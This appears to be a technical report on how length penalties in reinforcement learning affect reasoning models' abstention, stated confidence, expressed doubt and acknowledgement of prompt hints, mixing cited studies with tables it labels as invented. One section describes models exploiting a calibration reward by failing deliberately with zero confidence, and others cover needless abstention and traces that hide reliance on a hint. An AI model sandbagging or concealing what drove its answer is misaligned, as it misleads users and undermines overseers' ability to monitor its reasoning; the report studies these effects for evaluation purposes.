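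These are large gains in reliability, but they also involve many lost answers:

| Per 100 problems | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, always answers | 16 | 84 | 0 |
| Smaller model, 90% abstention | 6.4 | 3.6 | 90 |
| Larger model, always answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Larger model, 90% abstention | 9.1 | 0.9 | 90 |

By abstaining, the larger model avoids about 56 wrong answers but loses about 34 right ones. That may suit someone who can pass the declined problems to a better model, but it would be a bad result for someone with no alternative. A lower abstention reward would make the model abstain less often.

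Liu and colleagues use a similar detector to look for unanswerable questions. When its confidence is high enough, they interrupt the trace and encourage the model to abstain. On the flawed mathematics problems, this raised abstention by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B, the model declined a third of the answerable questions and did no better overall than it had without the method. In this second test, the prompt already encouraged abstention and the questions covered more subjects. A detector therefore needs testing on the questions and prompts that the model will face.

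### A scoring sheet

The following test uses three groups of questions. The first contains problems that the starting model solves in at least 20% of 16 attempts. The second contains the same problems with one necessary fact removed. The third contains problems with known answers that the starting model never solves, even with twice the usual token limit.

To make a problem unanswerable, it is better to remove a single number or condition than a whole paragraph, which would make the gap too obvious, and to check by hand that the answer can't be worked out without it. Removing an irrelevant detail from some of the answerable problems prevents the model from treating any sign of editing as a reason to decline.

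The table shows invented results for 100 responses in each group.

| Questions | Response | Control | Length-trained | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Right answer | 70 | 64 | Right |
| | Wrong answer | 18 | 16 | Wrong |
| | Abstains | 4 | 18 | Needless abstention |
| | Unfinished | 8 | 2 | Unfinished |
| Fact removed | Gives an answer | 35 | 29 | Wrong |
| | Abstains and names the gap | 48 | 50 | Proper abstention |
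| | Abstains without naming it | 7 | 19 | Proper, but unexplained |
| | Unfinished | 10 | 2 | Unfinished |
| Out of reach | Wrong answer | 70 | 73 | Wrong |
| | Abstains | 10 | 25 | Proper abstention |
| | Unfinished | 20 | 2 | Unfinished |

The length-trained model abstains more often than the control but is no better at telling which questions can be answered. It abstains 69 times on the questions with a fact removed, compared with 55 for the control, and it also abstains needlessly 14 more times. Nearly all its extra abstentions on the questions with a fact removed fail to name the missing fact.

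The solvable questions can be rerun with a request to attempt every one, similar to the earlier request to be thorough. This would show whether the length-trained model can still solve the questions it declined. A hedged answer belongs in the row for the answer it gives, with a separate mark for the warning.

A combined score can add 1 for each right answer and subtract a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 1, the control scores −53 and the length-trained model −54. With a penalty of 2, they score −176 and −172, so which model ranks higher depends on the penalty. A model that always abstained would score 0 and beat both. Ravikumar shows this with real results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. At either penalty, always abstaining would have outscored all eight older models listed, including o1-preview, which was right 42.7% of the time. The combined score should therefore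 appear beside the separate counts.

All three models (the starting model, the control and the length-trained model) should take the test twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that says information may be missing. If the length-trained model abstains properly only with the second prompt, its users will need to know to include that warning in their own prompts.

Detecting a rise in needless abstention from 4% to 10% takes about 280 solvable questions per model, by the sample-size formula given earlier. A person should read every response that an automatic judge labels a needless abstention. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mistook even 5% of ordinary answers for abstentions, it would add about five false abstentions per 100 questions to the control's four real ones.

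## Testing whether stated confidence still matches accuracy

A model that answers a question can still warn its user by stating how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose it answers 444 to the polygon problem and states 95% confidence. If only 70% of its answers at that confidence are right, a user who trusts the number will check too few of them. A length-shaped reward could widen this gap even if accuracy and abstention stayed the same.

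### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration, which Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, apply to reasoning models, is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

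Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A model whose stated confidence is always 95% and whose accuracy is 70% has a calibration error of 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

The Brier score judges each answer separately. It is $(q - z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

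$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if it says 70%, and about 0.27 if it says 95% (lower is better). The 0.21 doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The rest is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the model's true chance of being right, so the expected score is lowest only when the model states that true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

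A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model can reach zero error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The user then can't tell from the confidence which answers to check. A third measure, AUROC, detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

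The three models in this invented example each get 70 of 100 answers right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the rest (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Calibration error can also change when the model's confidence doesn't. If a model always says 90% and training raises its accuracy from 50% to 60%, the error falls from 40 points to 30. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns about this for reinforcement learning in general. A length penalty can have the opposite effect, because any loss of accuracy raises an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same.

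### Why training on correctness alone leads to overconfidence

A correctness reward ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't correct a model that outputs 95% confidence too often. Ma and colleagues argue that such a reward also makes overconfidence worse, and give two theoretical reasons.

The first is that the model can earn full reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. It may then be just as certain on a new question where that kind of response is wrong. They claim to prove that every optimal solution looks like this, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses also earns full reward, though nothing in the reward preserves that spread.

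The second reason is a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Confident responses are more often right, so making right responses more likely also raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence. However, the derivation holds accuracy fixed in calculating which change would improve calibration, when accuracy would also rise. If 1% of responses go from wrong to right, accuracy rises by one percentage point and average confidence by at most one, so the change can't widen the gap between them.

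Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with ordinary group-relative training. On AIME 2024, the confidence implied by its token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five benchmarks, the calibration error of the confidence it stated in words fell from 0.435 to 0.372, because accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. But AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so the stated confidence had almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error alone would not have shown.

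In a cleaner test, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*) trained Qwen2.5-7B for correctness on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then evaluated it on six other datasets. Average accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%), so changes in accuracy can't explain why calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Adding confidence to the reward

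Damani and colleagues propose a reward called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from the score for correctness:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the stated confidence equals the true chance $p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This average rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance.

On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics, it was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward. On the six datasets not used in the HotpotQA training, RLCR's error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness reward but still large.

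In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in a different algebraic form and measured confidence on wrong answers separately. Before training, 88.6% of wrong answers had a confidence above 70%. After training, 3.9% did, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

The loss in accuracy from RLCR varies between models. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared RLCR with the correctness reward on mathematics. With RLCR, accuracy was 0.6 points lower on Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.4 points lower on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalizes high confidence in that reasoning when the answer is wrong. On the Llama model, this method recovered 4.6 of the 7.4 points, with slightly better calibration.

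Ma and colleagues instead separate the objectives of correctness and calibration. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training reinforces the tokens before the marker only for correctness and those after it only for calibration. Across five benchmarks, this gave 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, their method's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error rose to 0.258.

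However, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, note that the confidence reward in this method is not a proper scoring rule. It measures the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the group's pass rate with whether the response was right. Suppose the two have equal weight, the pass rate is 70%, and the model can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. The target is then 85% for right responses and 35% for wrong ones, and the model does best by always saying 85%.

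#### Confidence that stays near the top

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled three models with default settings (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. They also prove that as a model uses a confidence value less often, the training signal for that value shrinks proportionally. A model that says 95% on 98 of 100 responses to a hard question therefore learns very slowly to say 30%.

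Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced calibration error, but the model's confidence values stayed bunched together. Its pass rate was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. AUROC didn't improve during training either. On the final mathematics benchmarks, however, it was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the starting model, so the ranking of answers by confidence improved there.

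They address this by first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence evenly, then applying reinforcement learning. The added step lowered RLCR's average calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects, without reducing accuracy.

Because stated confidence values bunch together, an unchanged average after a length penalty is weak evidence that confidence still matches accuracy. A model that gives 95% confidence almost regardless of the question will probably keep doing so when its reasoning gets shorter and its answers get worse.

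#### Rewards a model can exploit

A calibration reward can also encourage a model to fail on purpose, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues work out which rewards allow this. RLCR doesn't, because a real attempt with probability $p$ of success earns $p^2$ on average, while a deliberate failure earns nothing. If the Brier term has double weight, though, the attempt earns $p(2p - 1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%.

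They tested the double-weight reward on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed:

| Questions | Correctness reward | Double-weight Brier term | Single-weight Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% | 20.3% |

The double-weight term cut accuracy by more than half on the hard questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones. On a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. Models trained with exploitable rewards sometimes gave up by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which can look like modesty.

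### What longer reasoning does to confidence

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On average, calibration improved with effort, mostly where accuracy also improved. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

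They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. From low to high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since none of the answers were right, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in wrong answers. But this selection leaves out every question that more reasoning fixed. The result supports a warning about persistent errors, but not the paper's broader claim that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

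*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5's performance on SimpleQA at minimal effort, which used no reasoning tokens, and moderate effort, which used about 1,000 per question. Moderate effort improved both the numerical confidence GPT-5 gave on request and the confidence it conveyed with words such as "probably", which a small trained model converted to numbers.

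These findings may be compatible, because one study compares some reasoning with more reasoning, while the other compares no reasoning with some. On an obscure factual question, a little reasoning may turn up a competing answer, which gives the model a reason to doubt its first one. Further reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and may only add arguments for its guess. The studies also used different models, all from 2025, so this explanation is speculative.

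*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Trace length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69, about as well as most purpose-built uncertainty scores. Among responses of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.52. The AUROC of TokUR, a score that needs five extra passes through the model, fell from 0.70 to 0.60, so part of its predictive power came from length.

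A length penalty reduces the differences in length between responses, so it could weaken any warning system that depends on those differences. A user who treats an unusually long trace as a sign of trouble would lose that signal too.

Braun and colleagues also describe a controlled test that keeps the question and answer the same and pads the reasoning with filler that adds no information about the answer. If an uncertainty estimate shifts, it depends on length itself. The scores in their comparison come mostly from token probabilities and repeated sampling, but a developer could run the same test on stated confidence.

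#### Why effort studies don't settle the question

An effort setting changes how long the same model reasons, whereas training with a length penalty changes the model itself. Training may reinforce traces in which the model doesn't check its first answer, and it may then report high confidence in answers it would previously have rated lower. It may also keep saying 95% after it has stopped checking its work. Or its confidence may become more accurate, if the penalty mainly removes text that argues for a wrong answer. Studies that vary only the effort setting can't distinguish these possibilities.

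No published study appears to have measured stated confidence before and after training with a length penalty. The closest work, by Zeng and colleagues, covers safety, hallucination and performance in several languages. A developer who needs to know how a length penalty affects calibration will therefore have to measure it.

### Measuring confidence in all three models

The starting model, the control and the length-trained model all answer the same questions. After each answer, a separate message asks for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right. Asking afterwards keeps the request from changing the reasoning. Using the same wording throughout probably matters more than which wording is used, since Mei and colleagues found that four ways of asking for confidence gave similar calibration.

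The developer then sorts the questions into bands by the starting model's pass rate, using separate samples, and compares the models within each band. In these invented results, each band has the same number of answers from each model:

| | Control, easy | Length-trained, easy | Control, hard | Length-trained, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Average confidence | 93% | 94% | 75% | 75% |
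| Confidence when right | 95% | 95% | 85% | 76.5% |
| Confidence when wrong | 75% | 85% | 65% | 74% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 25 points for the control and 35 for the length-trained model. The whole increase comes from lower accuracy, because average confidence is 75% in both models. The length term also makes confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The control is 20 points more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, but the length-trained model is only 2.5 points more confident. A user who rechecks every answer with confidence below 70% would catch many of the control's mistakes but probably far fewer of the length-trained model's.

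The rise in confidence on wrong answers needs one more check, because a less accurate model gets some easier questions wrong and may reasonably have been more confident about those. Comparing only the questions that both models got wrong removes most of this effect. With about 300 such questions and a standard deviation of 20 points in each model's confidence, the comparison can detect a difference of about five points with 80% power.

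Measuring calibration error also requires many answers. With 30 answers in a bin at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would still differ from 70% by about 7 percentage points on average, through chance. The developer should therefore use the same bins and the same number of answers for every model, and report the Brier score alongside calibration error. Responses with no answer should again be counted separately.

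If the length-trained model is more overconfident than the control, the two models can rate each other's responses to help find the cause. If the length-trained model's confidence matches accuracy when it reads the control's full traces but not when it reads its own, its short traces probably leave out evidence that it could still use. If it is overconfident about both, training has changed how it judges an answer.

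Reviewing the reasoning may also restore some of the lost calibration. Mei and colleagues gave each reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws before estimating the confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the model had been trained to reason more briefly, the fresh copy would have less reasoning to inspect.

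### Where to apply the length penalty

Arora and Zanette's penalty, as Nohara and colleagues write it, depends on the length of the whole response, so it also applies to anything the model writes about its confidence. A bare "70%" adds almost nothing to the penalty, but a written analysis of what might be wrong, which RLCR asks for before the number, adds more.

Suppose the analysis takes 300 tokens and each token lowers the reward by 0.0001, for a total of 0.03. Correcting a stated confidence from 95% to a true 70% improves the Brier term by 0.0625, which is more than the penalty, but correcting it from 95% to a true 90% improves it by only 0.0025. The penalty would therefore train the model to skip the analysis wherever it is only slightly overconfident, but the size of the correction isn't clear until the analysis is done.

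It seems better to exempt the text about confidence from the length penalty, put it after the final answer, and limit its length. Reasoning there can't change the answer, so the model gains little by moving its problem-solving into the exempt part. The developer should still record the length of each part separately. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports a run without a length penalty in which the reasoning stayed about the same length while the answer text grew rapidly.

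Even with this text exempt, there is still the harder problem of how a length penalty on the reasoning combines with a Brier term. The calculations below apply the formulas above and are not experimental results.

The Brier term can reward checks that a correctness reward alone would not. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a check would reveal whether it is right without helping to fix it. The check would not change the average correctness reward, but it would raise the average RLCR reward from 0.49 to 0.70, because the model could then report 100% or 0% confidence. With a length penalty of 0.0001 per token, the check would increase the net reward if it took fewer than 2,100 tokens.

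But the Brier term also makes long attempts at hard problems less attractive. The 4,000-token attempt from the earlier payoff examples loses 0.38 to the length penalty. With a correctness reward, it beats an instant wrong answer if its chance of success, $p$, is above 38%. With RLCR, its expected reward is only $p^2 - 0.38$, so $p$ must be above 62% for it to beat an instant wrong answer with 0% confidence.

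Charging only right answers for their length doesn't remove this problem. Under the bounded charge, where a right answer earns $1 - \alpha f$, adding the Brier term changes the average reward for an attempt to

$$p(1 - \alpha f) - p(1 - p) = p(p - \alpha f)$$

At $\alpha$ = 0.4, a full-length attempt ($f$ = 1) with less than a 40% chance of success earns less than a deliberate failure. This breaks a condition that Tan and colleagues prove is necessary: a right answer stated with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

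Multiplying the Brier term by $1 - \alpha$, or 0.6 in this example, restores the condition. Even the longest attempt then earns $0.6p^2$ on average, which is always more than a deliberate failure earns. The separate rewards that Ma and colleagues use would also remove the incentive to fail deliberately, because calibration would no longer affect the reward for the reasoning tokens. But the reasoning would then earn nothing for checks that only make the stated confidence more accurate, and a length penalty on it would teach the model to skip them.

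## Testing whether doubt disappears from the reasoning and the answer

Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage. They judge it by the words around the answer, and a length-shaped reward may remove three kinds of these: second thoughts in the reasoning, caveats in the answer, and acknowledgments of outside influence. Suppose a user poses the polygon problem and mentions that a colleague got 550. The model may write "wait, do three diagonals meet here?" in its trace and warn in its answer that it didn't recheck the triple crossings. If it answers 550 because of the colleague, it may also say so.

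Doubtful words, checking of steps, caveats in the answer, and mentions of bad influences can each disappear without the others. A model that stops writing "wait" may have stopped checking its steps, or it may check them in fewer words. Someone who reads only the answer loses nothing if it keeps its caveats. Someone who monitors traces for bad influences cares most about whether the model mentions them. Counting doubtful words can't separate these cases, so each needs its own test.

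### Counting second thoughts

Arora and Zanette counted how often a model backtracked on MATH-500. After training with their length penalty, the average fell from 19.14 backtracks per response to 6.39, a 67% drop.

Part of the drop in backtracking is automatic, because shorter responses contain fewer words of every kind. At the strongest penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,086 tokens to 1,678. If the backtracking counts refer to this model, the rate fell only from 4.7 to 3.8 per 1,000 tokens, or by 19%. The length term may not have caused all of the drop either. The same training without a length term still shortened responses to 3,416 tokens, because the software divided each response's loss by its length, and the backtracking comparison doesn't include a model trained that way.

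*ARBOR* (2026), a method for finding errors in long traces, handles the same problem by converting its counts to rates per 100 steps. These rates still predicted wrong answers well overall, but on one task none of the signals tested helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones once length was accounted for.

The small LessWrong experiment described earlier measured how often its models wrote "wait" per token. The rate fell during training on mathematics. Among correct responses to the same problem, the longest usually had a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short correct responses also favoured fewer second thoughts per token. But on multiple-choice questions, the length-trained model's overall rate was about the same as the control's, and its short traces contained "wait" more often than short traces from the control or the starting model.

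The authors think this looks like Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are split into groups. Strictly, the fall and the rise come from different tasks. But the reversal could also happen on a single task without the model doubting more on any question, as in this invented example:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
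| Control, average uses of "wait" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Control, rate per 1,000 tokens | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Length-trained, tokens | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Length-trained, average uses of "wait" | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Length-trained, rate per 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 4 | 3.0 |

The length-trained model has a lower rate on both questions. But its rate looks four times as high as the control's if an evaluator compares only the 500-token traces, because the control writes 500 tokens on the easy question and the length-trained model writes 500 on the hard one. Matching traces by length removes the effect of having less room but can introduce a difference in difficulty. It is safest to compare traces of similar length on the same question, and to report the count per response and the rate per token as well.

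Which words a test counts as signs of doubt also matters. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found "wait" in 73% of the expressions of doubt it examined. A later study by most of the same researchers, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5 pick out the one word or phrase that signalled each doubt in 9,600 traces. For the Qwen3 models, the signal was "maybe" in 38% of cases and "wait" in only 12%. For OLMo, the most common signal was "perhaps".

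An evaluator who counts only the word "wait" could mistake a change in wording for a loss of doubt. It is better to build the word list from the traces of the starting model, the control and the length-trained model, and to have a person read a sample for doubts the list misses.

### Whether losing the words costs accuracy

Many second thoughts don't improve the answer. In an example from Rakotonirina and colleagues, the starting model verified its answer seven more times after reaching it. One of their models with shortened reasoning verified it three more times and another not at all, yet all three models answered correctly.

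The first of the two studies by Kim and colleagues used a model to judge doubts that four reasoning models raised without any visible error to prompt them. On average, 24% of these doubts came when the reasoning had actually gone wrong. That is better than randomly placed doubts would do only if the reasoning was wrong less than 24% of the time overall.

A second experiment in that study shows that expressing doubt can help a model even if the doubt doesn't identify the mistake. The researchers took failed attempts by two base models, which rarely question their own work, and cut them off at several points. They then inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts recovered. When attempts were cut off 90% of the way through and continued without the phrase, they almost never recovered.

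The experiment used only failed attempts, so it can't show how often the phrase would make a right answer wrong. Suppose the phrase fixes 15% of wrong attempts and ruins 3% of right ones. If a model is right 40% of the time, adding the phrase raises its accuracy by 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 3 = 7.8 points. If it is right 90% of the time, its accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Removing second thoughts could therefore help on easy problems but do serious harm on hard ones.

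#### What self-distillation removed

The second study by Kim and colleagues is about self-distillation, in which one copy of a model is given the solution to a problem and another copy learns to imitate its responses without the solution. On 100 mathematics problems, the model wrote 13,054 tokens per response, including 183 doubt words, when it didn't have the solution, and 1,873 tokens, including 9 doubt words, when it was given the full solution. Doubt words fell from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens, so the shorter length explains only part of the change.

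The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct responses of each kind:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on the short, confident examples cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than half, even though every training example was correct. These examples expressed less doubt than the others, but they were also about a sixth as long, and a response written with access to the solution can skip the search that a model needs when it doesn't have the solution.

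To isolate the effect of doubt words, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary group-relative training on the same model but penalized ten of these words wherever they appeared, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is causal evidence that suppressing these words can reduce accuracy. It doesn't show that losing the words themselves causes the drop, because the list includes "check" and "alternatively", and a model that avoids them may also avoid checking or trying another approach. Penalizing ten equally common neutral words in another run would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the way the model writes.

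Other results in the study show that a model can express less doubt without becoming less accurate. Ordinary group-relative training made Qwen3-8B use fewer doubt words while its accuracy on new contest problems stayed about the same. In chemistry, where the training set had only six main types of question, self-distillation shortened responses and raised scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressed doubt matters most when a model has to handle many different kinds of problem. A developer who tests only on questions like those in training could therefore miss the harm caused by suppressing doubt.

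*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) compares two kinds of self-distillation, one of which also trains the model's attention to its earlier reasoning. That method produced shorter responses with fewer doubt words and higher accuracy than the other. Under both methods, wrong responses contained more doubt words than right ones. Suppressing doubt can still be harmful, since a model may produce more doubt words on problems that are hard for it.

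None of these experiments added a length penalty, so they show how one could lower accuracy but not whether it does. A developer could test this by repeating the inserted-doubt test on right and wrong traces from all three models, along with continuations that have no inserted phrase. If the phrase corrects many more of the length-trained model's wrong answers than the control model's, without making more right answers wrong, the length term has probably removed checks that the model can still perform.

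### Whether the model mentions what it relied on

In the usual test, an evaluator asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to the hinted option, the evaluator checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The share of traces that mentioned the hint fell from 62.2% to 51.5% after length training, compared with 30.1% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

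The LessWrong experiment reached the opposite conclusion with a different scoring rule. A judging model checked whether each trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. By this standard, acknowledgement rose with the length penalty in Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It also rose in Arora and Zanette's own 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

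Both findings can be true of the same model. A trace may mention that a professor favours A, promise to reason independently, and then settle on A. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge doesn't. In these invented results for 100 switched answers, mentions fall while acknowledged reliance doubles:

| What the trace does | Before length training | After |
|---|---|---|
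| Gives the hint as a reason | 15 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but not as a reason | 47 | 22 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 38 | 48 |

A keyword search is also more likely to find a mention in a longer trace. If each 1,000 tokens had an independent 25% chance of containing a mention, 58% of 3,000-token traces would contain at least one, compared with 44% of 2,000-token traces.

Models also mention the hint at quite different rates depending on whether it comes at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The LessWrong post reproduced Arora and Zanette's numbers on all but one checkpoint, but only after testing the hint in different positions. It used the middle for its main results because that position is more common in earlier work and made the models switch most often. An evaluator should use the same positions for every model and report each one separately.

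#### How much of the rise comes from length

Shorter traces were more likely to acknowledge the hint even before training, so a model could improve simply by writing more of them. To estimate this effect, the authors took the starting model's rate of acknowledgement at each length and applied it to the length-trained model's mix of lengths:

$$\text{expected rate} = \sum_b w_b^{\text{trained}} \, f_b^{\text{start}}$$

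Here $w_b^{\text{trained}}$ is the share of the length-trained model's traces in length band $b$, and $f_b^{\text{start}}$ is the fraction of the starting model's traces in that band that acknowledge the hint. Suppose the starting model acknowledges the hint in 50% of short traces and 30% of long ones. If it writes equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 40%. If 90% of the length-trained model's traces are short, its expected rate is 48%. If its actual rate is 60%, the change in length accounts for 8 of the 20 points gained and leaves 12 unexplained.

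In the real data, about 59% of the rise remained unexplained at the strongest penalty. The authors found no convincing cause in the models' activations or backtracking. The calculation starts from the model before any reinforcement learning, so the unexplained part may also include training effects unrelated to the length term. Short traces may also come from different kinds of questions after training than before, as in the counts of "wait".

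Some of these failures could come from chance switches. A model sometimes gives a different answer when asked the same question twice, and the new answer may happen to match the hint. The test then counts a failure even though the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. If 80 answers switch because of the hint and the model acknowledges it in 40 of those traces, the true rate is 50%. Adding 20 chance switches lowers the measured rate to 40%. A length-trained model that answers more consistently would therefore seem more open about its reasons, even if its true rate were the same. Asking each question a second time without the hint would show how often each model switches by chance.

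A follow-up test is harder to explain this way. The models read a trace and answered whether the hint had been a significant input, with the question asked in both positive and negative forms to cancel any habit of answering yes. The length-trained model was more likely than the starting model to acknowledge using the hint, even when both read the same traces, written by the starting model. This improvement may not continue under stronger penalties, because acknowledgement peaked at a certain trace length in all the versions of Qwen3-4B, and further shortening could push traces below that length.

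Evidence from other training methods also suggests that short reasoning isn't necessarily less honest. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes training that made reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer, while reducing backtracking on all four benchmarks by up to 0.63 statements on average. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares a token cutoff, a stated target length and Moonshot's group-relative penalty under the same training setup. As its title indicates, training for shorter reasoning doesn't always do this harm, but a developer can't assume that a particular length reward avoids it.

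### Refusals and ordinary answers

The LessWrong post also reports a test of the responses users see. Three models received about 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, and their responses were sorted into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. Compared with the controls, terse refusals became more common in all three models. The reported standard errors imply rises of about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the DeepSeek model and 3 for the Nemotron model. Explained refusals became rarer, while compliance changed only slightly and in no consistent direction.

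The models still refused about as often, so they had not become less cautious. But the user learns less about what was wrong with the request, which matters if the model has misunderstood a legitimate one. The length penalty in this experiment applied to both the trace and the answer.

In a test of ordinary conversation, Qwen3-4B answered 100 single-turn prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, after training with the length term and after training without it. A judging model, given only the answers, found similar rates of confident false statements, confusion, inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information in both sets.

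A sample of 100 would reliably detect only large changes. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a fault in 5% of the control's answers would have to rise to about 17% for an 80% chance of detection. If 20% of the control's answers contained a useful caveat, that share would have to fall to about 7%. Comparing answers to the same prompt can make somewhat smaller changes detectable. The judge also had no separate category for missing caveats, so the result is weak evidence that useful caveats were kept.

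### Judging whether a caveat was warranted

Fewer caveats can be an improvement, because a model that adds "this may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The test should therefore measure whether the model adds caveats to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

The test can use 400 questions in two equal groups. In the first, the answer needs a warning because the model is often wrong or because the answer depends on an unstated assumption. In the second, the model is reliably right and the answer doesn't depend on an unstated assumption. For questions that depend on one, the evaluator writes down the necessary warning before seeing any answers. The evaluator sorts the other questions by each model's own pass rate, since more of a model's answers need warnings if it has become less accurate.

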